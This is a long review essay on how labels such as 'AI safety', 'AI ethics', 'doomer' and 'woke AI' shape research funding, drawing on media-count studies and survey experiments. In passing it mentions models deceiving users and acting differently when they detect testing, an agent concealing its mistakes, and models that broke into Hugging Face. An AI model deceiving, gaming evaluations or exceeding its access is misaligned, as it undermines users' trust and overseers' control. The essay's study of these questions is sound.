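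Researchers in ethics and safety sometimes use different names for closely related work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* pairs "transparency" in ethics with "interpretability" in safety, since both are meant to make a model's workings visible. It also pairs "accountability" with "scalable oversight", since both concern how people can reliably supervise AI. The two fields' aims differ, because safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers see it as one of justice. A funder who chose projects by aim could support one field's work and reject the other's, though their methods might overlap a good deal.

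In 2020 Critch and Krueger worried that extinction risk from AI would become a partisan issue, as climate change had. They cited research suggesting that this kind of political pressure can affect which problems scientists choose to study. If so, a label could change which projects scientists propose, before funders see any proposals.

### Loose terms on both sides

Scholars have been careless with the terms too. Swoboda and colleagues criticise Buolamwini for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and "structural violence" (harm done by unjust institutions) without distinguishing them. They also criticise Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, for using "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. They find the same fault on the other side of the debate, in an article by Bengio that treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as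 synonyms, and in a well-known overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that uses "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining how they differ.

One solution is to use "existential risk" only for extinction, as most people in the AI debate do. Philosophers such as Ord also use it for a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. The narrower meaning is clearer, but it leaves out the permanent loss of control that Christiano warned about.

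Bareis and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind the academic literature on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they found 233 entries in two large scholarly databases and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. Many papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Many also moved from "AI" to "artificial general intelligence" without defining the second term, and calculated probabilities for events whose likelihood nobody can check. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which future AI depends.

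Whether an AI is conscious and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. A model that hides information to reach a goal can do damage whether or not it has any experience, so a good argument against machine consciousness leaves much of the case for misalignment unaffected. The review is therefore a stronger criticism of those papers than of the risk. It is also a limited count, because Bareis and colleagues write "many" and "a considerable proportion" without giving numbers. They acknowledge that they missed work outside the two databases, and much of the argument about AI risk takes place in blogs, books and preprints.

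They also merge some claims themselves. They credit Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance with helping to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the enemies in his manifesto.

### Three projects and the funders who might refuse them

Suppose three research teams apply for funding. One wants to run cancer-detection software on records from patients whose diagnoses are known, and compare how often it misses cancers in patients of different races. Another plans an uplift study on bioweapons, in which two groups of novices attempt the same biology tasks and only one group has an AI model's help. The third wants to give models tasks in which deceiving the user would help them succeed, and see whether they behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

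| Project | Labels it would attract | Funders likely to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Racial error rates in medical software | "AI ethics" from researchers, "woke AI" from some conservatives | A US federal agency whose appointees object to the subject; a donor who funds only catastrophic-risk research |
| Help with bioweapons | "AI safety" or "security" from most people, "doomer" from some accelerationists | A foundation that funds civil rights work; an investor who sees no customer |
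| Deceptive models | "AI safety" from researchers, "doomer" from accelerationists, "distraction" from some ethics researchers | A funder of present-harm research; an investor who shares Andreessen's views |

The three projects are hypothetical, and the last column contains predictions based on what such funders say they want. The prediction about federal agencies is based on the August 2025 executive order on grants. The bioweapons project would probably be the easiest to fund, because governments that dislike both "woke" and "doomer" research still worry about terrorism.

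The labels also obscure what the projects have in common. Software that misses cancers can kill patients, so the first project is safety research in the ordinary sense. The project on deception could be about present harm, since an AI agent that conceals its mistakes can cost a customer money today. A funder also can't learn from a label whether the medical study has enough patients to detect a difference, or whether novices in a laboratory behave like terrorists.

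A refusal would not prove that the label caused it. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might read the medical study in full and still turn it down because other funders could pay for it. An appointee who rejected it on seeing the word "racial" in the title would be a clearer case of framing. The two refusals would look the same in a grant database. The difference would show if the medical team reapplied with the same methods under the title "diagnostic reliability across patient groups". The appointee might then approve it, but the donor should still say no.

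### The distraction argument in premises

The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from present harms. A Nature editorial made this argument in 2023. So did Gebru, who saw the extinction story as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and loss of privacy.

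Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves; it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks; and it leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI.
2. If the talk has those effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does now.

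Critics conclude that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. For each effect the critics cite, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that worry about AI risk attracted the money, a claim better tested with investment records than by argument. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

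Technology executives are prominent in the debate over AI risk, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, and they played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues infer that executives get their influence from wealth and power. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the same comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI companies found a new method. Tobacco companies asked for more research on present harm, whereas AI companies talk about future harm. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

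The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, has no document showing a plan, as he in effect acknowledges by guessing that the executives simply saw the story's power. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the May 2023 statement, and more than 100 professors of AI signed it, but he attributes it to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's response to the Gemini pictures and a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks. These examples are weak evidence. Google could apologise for embarrassing pictures and still prefer to talk to governments about distant dangers. The OpenAI complaint could even support the critics, who would expect a company to speak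 loudly about extinction while silencing staff about specific risks.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job loss. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians had not abandoned present harms, while Bareis and colleagues cite the vetoed bill as a sign that existential risk was shaping policy. Both conclusions can be right, because the vetoed bill took up legislators' time but did not become law.

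The second premise of the distraction argument assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, so more for one risk means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that worry about one AI risk can spread to others. They cite a blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and they call this evidence "suggestive". They also concede that there may be "some" distraction. Someone focused on bias, for example, might prioritize cleaning the training data, which someone focused on extinction might think useless.

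They judge the argument largely unsupported. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper states his affiliation, and readers can check its reasoning step by step, so the affiliation is a reason to read the paper carefully but not to dismiss it. Kayser-Bril's employer has a stake on the other side.

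### The best reply for the critics

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as requiring all four effects, so their version fails if any one is false. Gebru, Buolamwini and others who hold the argument don't need all four. A critic could drop the claim about investment and still argue that executives gained influence over policy, which would be enough to distract legislators.

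The critics can also say that Swoboda and colleagues make the wrong comparison. Interest in AI ethics may have grown since 2022 but still be smaller than it would have been without the talk of extinction. Attention in general may be able to grow, but summits have limited seats, legislatures limited time and foundations limited numbers of grantmakers. Experiments on individuals do not settle whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns in these institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

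Who gets heard on AI risk may matter more than how much attention the subject gets. The Nature editorial complained that the extinction story lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The people who build AI are the obvious experts on the danger of a future superintelligence, but the experts on a faulty benefits system include the people who lost their benefits. On this view, Buolamwini may move between kinds of harm deliberately, since a person who dies because software denied them treatment has lost everything, whether or not humanity survives.

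The reply makes the argument plausible but doesn't show that any project lost money, which only funding records could do. Proof of distraction also wouldn't show that the risk of extinction is small. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims both that existential risk lacks evidence and that talk of it distracts from surveillance and concentrated power. But either claim could be true without the other. A 10% risk would justify diverting some money, and talk of the risk might distract nobody even if the risk were zero.

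People worried about extinction make a similar argument. Yudkowsky complained that "AI safety" had come to mean short-term topics that are easy to fund. Like Gebru, he assumed that the wrong work can crowd out the right work.

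## What studies of news and social media have counted

If talk of extinction crowds out other worries, it should first take up more of what people read and hear. Researchers can check this by counting AI stories, and have done so in newspapers, on free news sites and on social media, over periods ranging from 1986 to September 2026. Most counted kinds of risk, such as job loss or loss of control, and far fewer counted the labels people give each other.

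### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three crowdworkers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. The list included the concern that people lose control of AI.

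Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, and worry about jobs also rose sharply in the later years. To see whether these trends went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on their labelled paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence, and found that fear of losing control rose there too.

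The tripling is based on few cases, since the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control across the thirty years, or about eight a year. Because cases were scarce, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern whenever at least one worker marked it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI and found that 81% of the paragraphs it identified were about military uses. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the relevant paragraphs.

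Fast and Horvitz could not say why coverage began rising sharply in 2009. The rise followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that met there. Because AI progress and publicity about risk came at about the same time, a yearly count of articles can't separate their effects.

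The newspaper's own subject keywords come closest to a label. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles from 2010 to 2015, but a keyword could make the published list by appearing on only two of those articles.

### Tweets, newspapers and interviews, 2015 to 2024

*Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024) sorts Twitter posts about AI ethics into a hierarchy of topics and a set of storylines that change with events. The posts date from 2015 to 2022, when AI ethics became a field. The study includes only posts on that subject, so it cannot show whether talk of extinction drew attention away from it.

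Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied a much wider range of texts, comprising 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets by verified accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. Their program placed words used in similar ways close together in a mathematical space and found clusters of neighbouring words, which the researchers then named. They treat the clusters as building blocks that people combine into larger frames. For example, a business founder might combine talk of AI chips with talk of an industrial revolution, while a critic might combine it with fear.

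On Twitter, the words nearest to the "Existential Risk" cluster are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Some of the other cluster names can mislead. "Acceleration", a newspaper cluster, has little to do with accelerationists, since its nearest words include "accelerated", "brave new" and "postpandemic". The words nearest to "X-risk Campaigns" include "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons" as well as "doomsday", so that cluster probably reflects the campaign against killer robots as much as warnings about extinction.

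Anthis and colleagues charted 36 of the Twitter clusters over time by how often up to 50 associated words appeared. This tracks vocabulary more closely than any count of articles about risk. But the tweets end in April 2023, a month before the one-sentence statement on extinction and six months before Andreessen's manifesto. The search terms included "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot" but not "AI" alone, so the collection lacks tweets that used only the abbreviation.

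They also held 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. One of the main disputes they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who engaged with the moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, but not both. When he hears words like "catastrophic", one software engineer said, "I switch off completely".

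Anthis and colleagues use this material to suggest how frames might move money the wrong way. A campaigner might argue that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate it strictly. The message gets shorter as it spreads, and investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming, which is a reason to invest. Their example is Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create one of the companies he now wants governments to stop.

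That is one founder's recollection, and Altman may have been teasing a critic. Anthis and colleagues state that they did not measure whether frames change the course of AI development. They also recruited interviewees through LinkedIn and spoke only to English speakers.

### News before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. They used frame semantics to analyse 49,120 sentences that mention AI, taken from 5,846 articles on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India.

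According to frame semantics, a word calls up a typical situation with roles in it. "Warn", for example, calls up a speaker who tells somebody about a danger. A program labels the situations and roles in each sentence, and researchers count how often each one occurs. These "frames" are smaller than the ones Entman described, because a single verb can trigger a frame and the frame need not promote any cause or remedy.

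Coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames.

Danger-related frames also appear in stories where AI is not the danger, such as one about police using AI to catch thieves. So two of the researchers read 400 randomly chosen sentences with such frames, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

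Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%. Vague threats leave readers to decide whether the danger is extinction, unemployment or cheating in exams, so a label can supply the missing detail.

The share of AI articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, the idea most closely tied to talk of extinction, held steady at about 1.9%, but the number of such articles rose from 15 before ChatGPT to 100 after. Somebody who read the news in general would therefore have met the idea nearly seven times as often. Both critics and defenders of the distraction argument could use this result, because talk of general intelligence reached many more people but did not push other AI topics aside.

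Some of the change may come from which outlets were writing about AI. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before ChatGPT, and the Indian sites had also published very little on AI until then. If outlets new to the subject write more alarming stories than the others, the average would rise even if no outlet changed its tone. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causes. They also left out sites that charge for access, including the New York Times, and concede that these may influence elite debate at least as much as the sites they studied.

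Earlier studies disagreed about the tone of AI news. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, most found it positive overall, while Nguyen and Hekman found that it gradually became more negative during the 2010s. Nguyen and Hekman also found that a few reporters wrote much of the coverage. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles they studied, so one person's choice of words can affect a count in specialist news.

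### Which harms the news reports

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, asked which dangers fill the news. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that reported effects of AI and listed the harms in each. That left 16,312 articles with at least one harm, which the model then sorted into types:

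| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images of children | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Stories about discrimination, privacy and other rights were more than four times as common as stories about existential risk, though an article can fall into several types. This is evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, in which extinction dominates the news. It is weaker evidence against the version about institutions, since a minister or a foundation president might pay more attention to one speech by a famous scientist than to a hundred stories about privacy.

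To check GPT-4o's sorting, Allaham and Kieslich's team classified 1,060 harms by hand, with the two coders agreeing almost completely. The model scored only 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and put 14.6% of the harms into plainly wrong types. The team therefore reported only the six types in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They dropped concentration of power, among others, so the figures don't show how often the news covered it. They also found no Latin American coverage and could not read most articles behind paywalls.

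Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of these articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. In Australia, New Zealand and their neighbours the right-wing figure was 23.1%, but it was based on very few articles. Existential risk was not a left-wing topic in these years, though its opponents called it one in 2026.

A second study of the same period, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 31,252 articles from six countries using a different list of risks. In the United States, right-wing outlets wrote most about malicious people misusing AI, and left-wing outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental damage. The global study probably hid this difference by grouping political deception and job loss under "societal". Counts of frames depend heavily on the categories the researcher starts with.

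A team led by Fabrizio Gilardi had suggested a list of four narratives that would suit the funding question better than the lists of harms in the two Allaham studies. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes the four, which include existential risk, effective accelerationism and immediate harms to society. A researcher who sorted articles by narrative and month could see whether one narrative grew as another shrank. The Allaham studies give one total for each harm over nearly three years.

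### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The posts had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and 173 million by 25 September. His warning spread further when Hubinger backed it with the extinction risk estimate that newspapers then misreported.

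Weeks of coverage followed. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to the public grew more in one week than in the past year. Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei endorsed ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. AI systems did not change on 8 September, so the posts must account for much of the sudden jump in attention. But rapid progress over the previous year, and the hacking incidents disclosed in July, had made the warning easier to believe.

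Axios pointed out that "doom" was again a catch-all term, now also covering AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Critics argued over whether Hubinger had made a public relations blunder or had tried to promote Anthropic, which was weeks from going public.

Critics on the left revived the distraction argument. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion piece in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) noted that the executives' warnings came just as people of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She thinks it matters little whether the executives believe what they say, because the talk is convenient either way. Counting stories about data centres and schools before and after 8 September could test her suspicion about the timing. Coxon's post complicates her argument, since it began the surge and he had just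 left the industry she thinks benefits from it.

Criticism from the right was louder. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned and spiked immediately afterwards.

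Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". He also found prominent critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype.

Johnston campaigns on AI safety and founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, so the attacks he counted were aimed at his own side. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI risk, but he did not count their posts in the same way.

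The larger difficulty is how Johnston chose the posts. Searching for phrases such as "doomer cult" will find people who use them, and a different list would have turned up different accounts and perhaps different lines of attack. The collection can show when these accounts stepped up their attacks, but not how common such attacks were on X as a whole. Some increase was also inevitable, because people were posting more about AI that month. To show that the attacks grew faster than discussion of AI, Johnston would need to compare them with all posts about AI.

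A simultaneous spike also doesn't prove coordination. Dozens of people who dislike AI regulation would probably respond to the same famous post in the same week without any plan. Identical wording, or posts that repeatedly appeared in the same order, would be better evidence.

Even with these limits, Johnston's analysis records a change in how people used the labels. "Woke AI" had been a complaint about chatbots and bias research. By September 2026, opponents were calling people who feared extinction "woke," including some who had spent years arguing with bias researchers. An official who wanted to avoid "woke" research might once have cut a fairness study and kept one on loss of control. If the new usage lasts, such an official may be suspicious of both.

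Hostility came from both sides. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used an AI model to label 64,776 posts from Reddit communities devoted to supporting or opposing AI. The model classed 35.6% of posts in the pro-AI communities as toxic, and 29.1% in the anti-AI ones. In the pro-AI communities, 63.5% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while those in the smaller anti-AI communities mostly attacked AI systems and companies. Opponents of AI on these forums may be artists who object to generated pictures, so the result has little bearing on safety research. A further 270,871 posts from general AI communities were far less toxic, which is a reason not to treat a few vocal accounts as representative of the public.

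### Labels, risk talk and money

| Study | Text | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times, 1986–2016 | Hopes and concerns, year by year |
| Anthis and colleagues | Newspapers and tweets, 2018–2024 | Clusters of words, charted on Twitter up to April 2023 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites, 2022–2023 | Danger talk, before and after ChatGPT |
| Allaham and colleagues | News from 27 countries, 2022–2024 | Types of harm, as one total |
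| Johnston | Selected accounts on X, 2026 | Lines of attack, including "doomer" and "woke", day by day |

Only Johnston tracks the labels over time, and he concentrates on a few weeks. The others track talk about risk, which can grow without any change in the labels. None of the studies links the text it analyzed to grants or investments. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that media coverage may affect the direction of research, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that it may attract investors, but neither team tested this.

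Linking text to funding would also require text that grantmakers write or read. The biggest collections consist mainly of free news sites and national newspapers, while Coefficient Giving's decisions depend mostly on internal memos by its staff. A label could be common in the Daily Mail and absent from those memos, or the reverse. Researchers would learn more from the blogs, forums and newsletters that grantmakers read, if they could identify them.

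The surge of September 2026 suits such a study because it began on a known day. If Coefficient Giving takes its usual two to six months from the start of an investigation to payment, grants that the surge prompted should appear between about November 2026 and March 2027. A researcher could compare them with grants from the same months a year earlier, and with daily counts of the labels in a random sample of posts about AI.

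## What survey experiments show about frames

An experiment can show whether alarming news changes people's minds, which a count of articles can't. The researcher randomly assigns what each person reads, so with a few thousand people, the groups are much alike in age, politics and earlier fear of AI. If the group that reads about extinction then worries more than the others, either the reading or chance caused the difference, and the researcher can calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a gap.

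Without random assignment, even a large change of opinion is hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered it and nobody raised it. The talk may well have persuaded the newcomers, but the audience chose to come, and no comparison group answered the same questions without hearing the talk. Some people may also have given a higher figure because they guessed that the organisers hoped for one.

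### Three experiments on the distraction argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about what AI does now. They ran three experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

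Hoes and Gilardi gave one group five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question, which they call "capability", mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May, the researchers asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and what its impact would be if it happened. In June, they asked all three questions.

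They registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because with that many, some results will look convincing by luck. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the correction.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
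| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm, if it happens | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

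The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In February, they also raised ratings of its ability to cause present harm, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered them.

The only result that supports the critics is a drop of 0.42 points in May, when readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less. The drop narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. The published June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they rule out a fall as large as May's but not a small one. The June experiment was not an exact repeat, since half of the May participants were British and each rated only one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated them all.

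In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to show the difference, or they may have imagined something milder than extinction.

A rating scale also lets people give every risk a high rating. Someone who became more worried about both extinction and discrimination would show no sign of distraction in this experiment, but as a grantmaker with a fixed budget they would still have to decide which to fund.

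Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

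### Making people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Respondents compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and respondents chose the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

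Jobs was the most effective theme, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and older people. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons did better than existential risk even though both themes concern catastrophe, and a funder of catastrophic-risk research might pay for work on either.

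Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to mobilise the public over AI risk. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But they did want support for their strategy, which is to campaign on jobs and children, win rules such as independent audits and testing before release, and then use those rules against catastrophic risks too. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

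The test had no control group, so it can rank the messages but can't show that any of them changed anyone's mind. Even the least popular message might increase concern. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist, pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as strongest about as often as weakest.

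In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction set off a surge of concern, which is further evidence that such warnings can move the public. The survey messages weren't attributed to a speaker, whereas Coxon had just quit his job at Anthropic, and that may have mattered more than his choice of theme.

The survey is even less useful for predicting how funders will respond. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people push away reminders of death, and that members of the AI safety community are unusual in acting on them. If they are right, an extinction frame could fail with the public but still persuade the donors and staff who fund catastrophic-risk research, many of whom come from that community.

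Messages about AI can cover both present harm and extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages as they heard them. The consultancy recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing the models that broke into Hugging Face, and finally raising catastrophes that people might cause. It did not randomly assign people to hear different messages, so the results don't show whether this order works better than another.

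### Changing the words and keeping the content

Headlines about extinction differ from headlines about discrimination in content as well as frame. To isolate the effect of a label, a researcher would have to change only the label. No experiment seems to have done this with "AI safety", "AI security" or "doomer". The closest experiment concerns human-like language about AI.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read an anthropomorphic version in which, for example, nobody understands how the models "think". The other half read a version in which nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame for harm and whether people might lose control of AI, AI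 will replace workers, safety testing works and AI is good for society. After excluding people who failed a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 815 responses, including those of a smaller group that read about catastrophic risks.

When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They also cite two earlier experiments, one of which labelled the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable". Neither found that such wording changed people's overall judgements.

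The 97 people who read about catastrophic risks became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe, but their answers about losing control of AI did not clearly change. A loss of confidence in testing could lead a funder to pay for better tests or to give up on testing.

The change in views about testing is less certain than the change in views about society, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading but the same question about society. If the later testing questions were harder to agree with, the average would have fallen even if views had not changed. Both analyses compared the group with its own earlier answers, although comparing it with the other groups would have been stronger.

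Hou and colleagues conclude that content probably matters more than style, at least after one reading. That may not hold for labels such as "doomer", which conveys both what a person believes and that the speaker thinks the belief is foolish. A verb such as "think", by contrast, adds little to an article about language models.

### Legislators and grant reviewers

All these experiments surveyed members of the public, and nearly all the answers were opinions. Concern expressed in a survey does not itself fund research, and greater public concern may not affect foundations at all.

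One experiment on AI did involve people with public money to spend. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators, with six versions assigned at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some, as a control, only described the organisation. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about competition with China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

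Compared with the control emails, emails with stories increased clicks and webinar sign-ups by 34%, and emails with expert information increased them by 28%. The ethics and competition frames did equally well. Schiff and Schiff report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this was true regardless of party. But they sent the emails in late 2021, a year before people began calling chatbots "woke", and Republican offices might now react differently to an email about biased facial recognition. Clicking also commits a legislator to nothing, and the experiment did not track budget decisions.

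The experiments on grant reviewers come from other sciences, mostly medicine. Funding records in those fields suggest that wording matters. According to *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), the chance that the Novo Nordisk Foundation would fund an application rose from 11% to 21% as the share of promotional words increased, even after the researchers controlled for the applicant's record and the subject. But applicants with better ideas may also describe them more boldly, so the wording may not have caused the increase.

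Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, changed only the applicant's name on 48 real proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each proposal had four versions, with a name that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. When 412 scientists reviewed three proposals each, the names made little or no difference to the scores.

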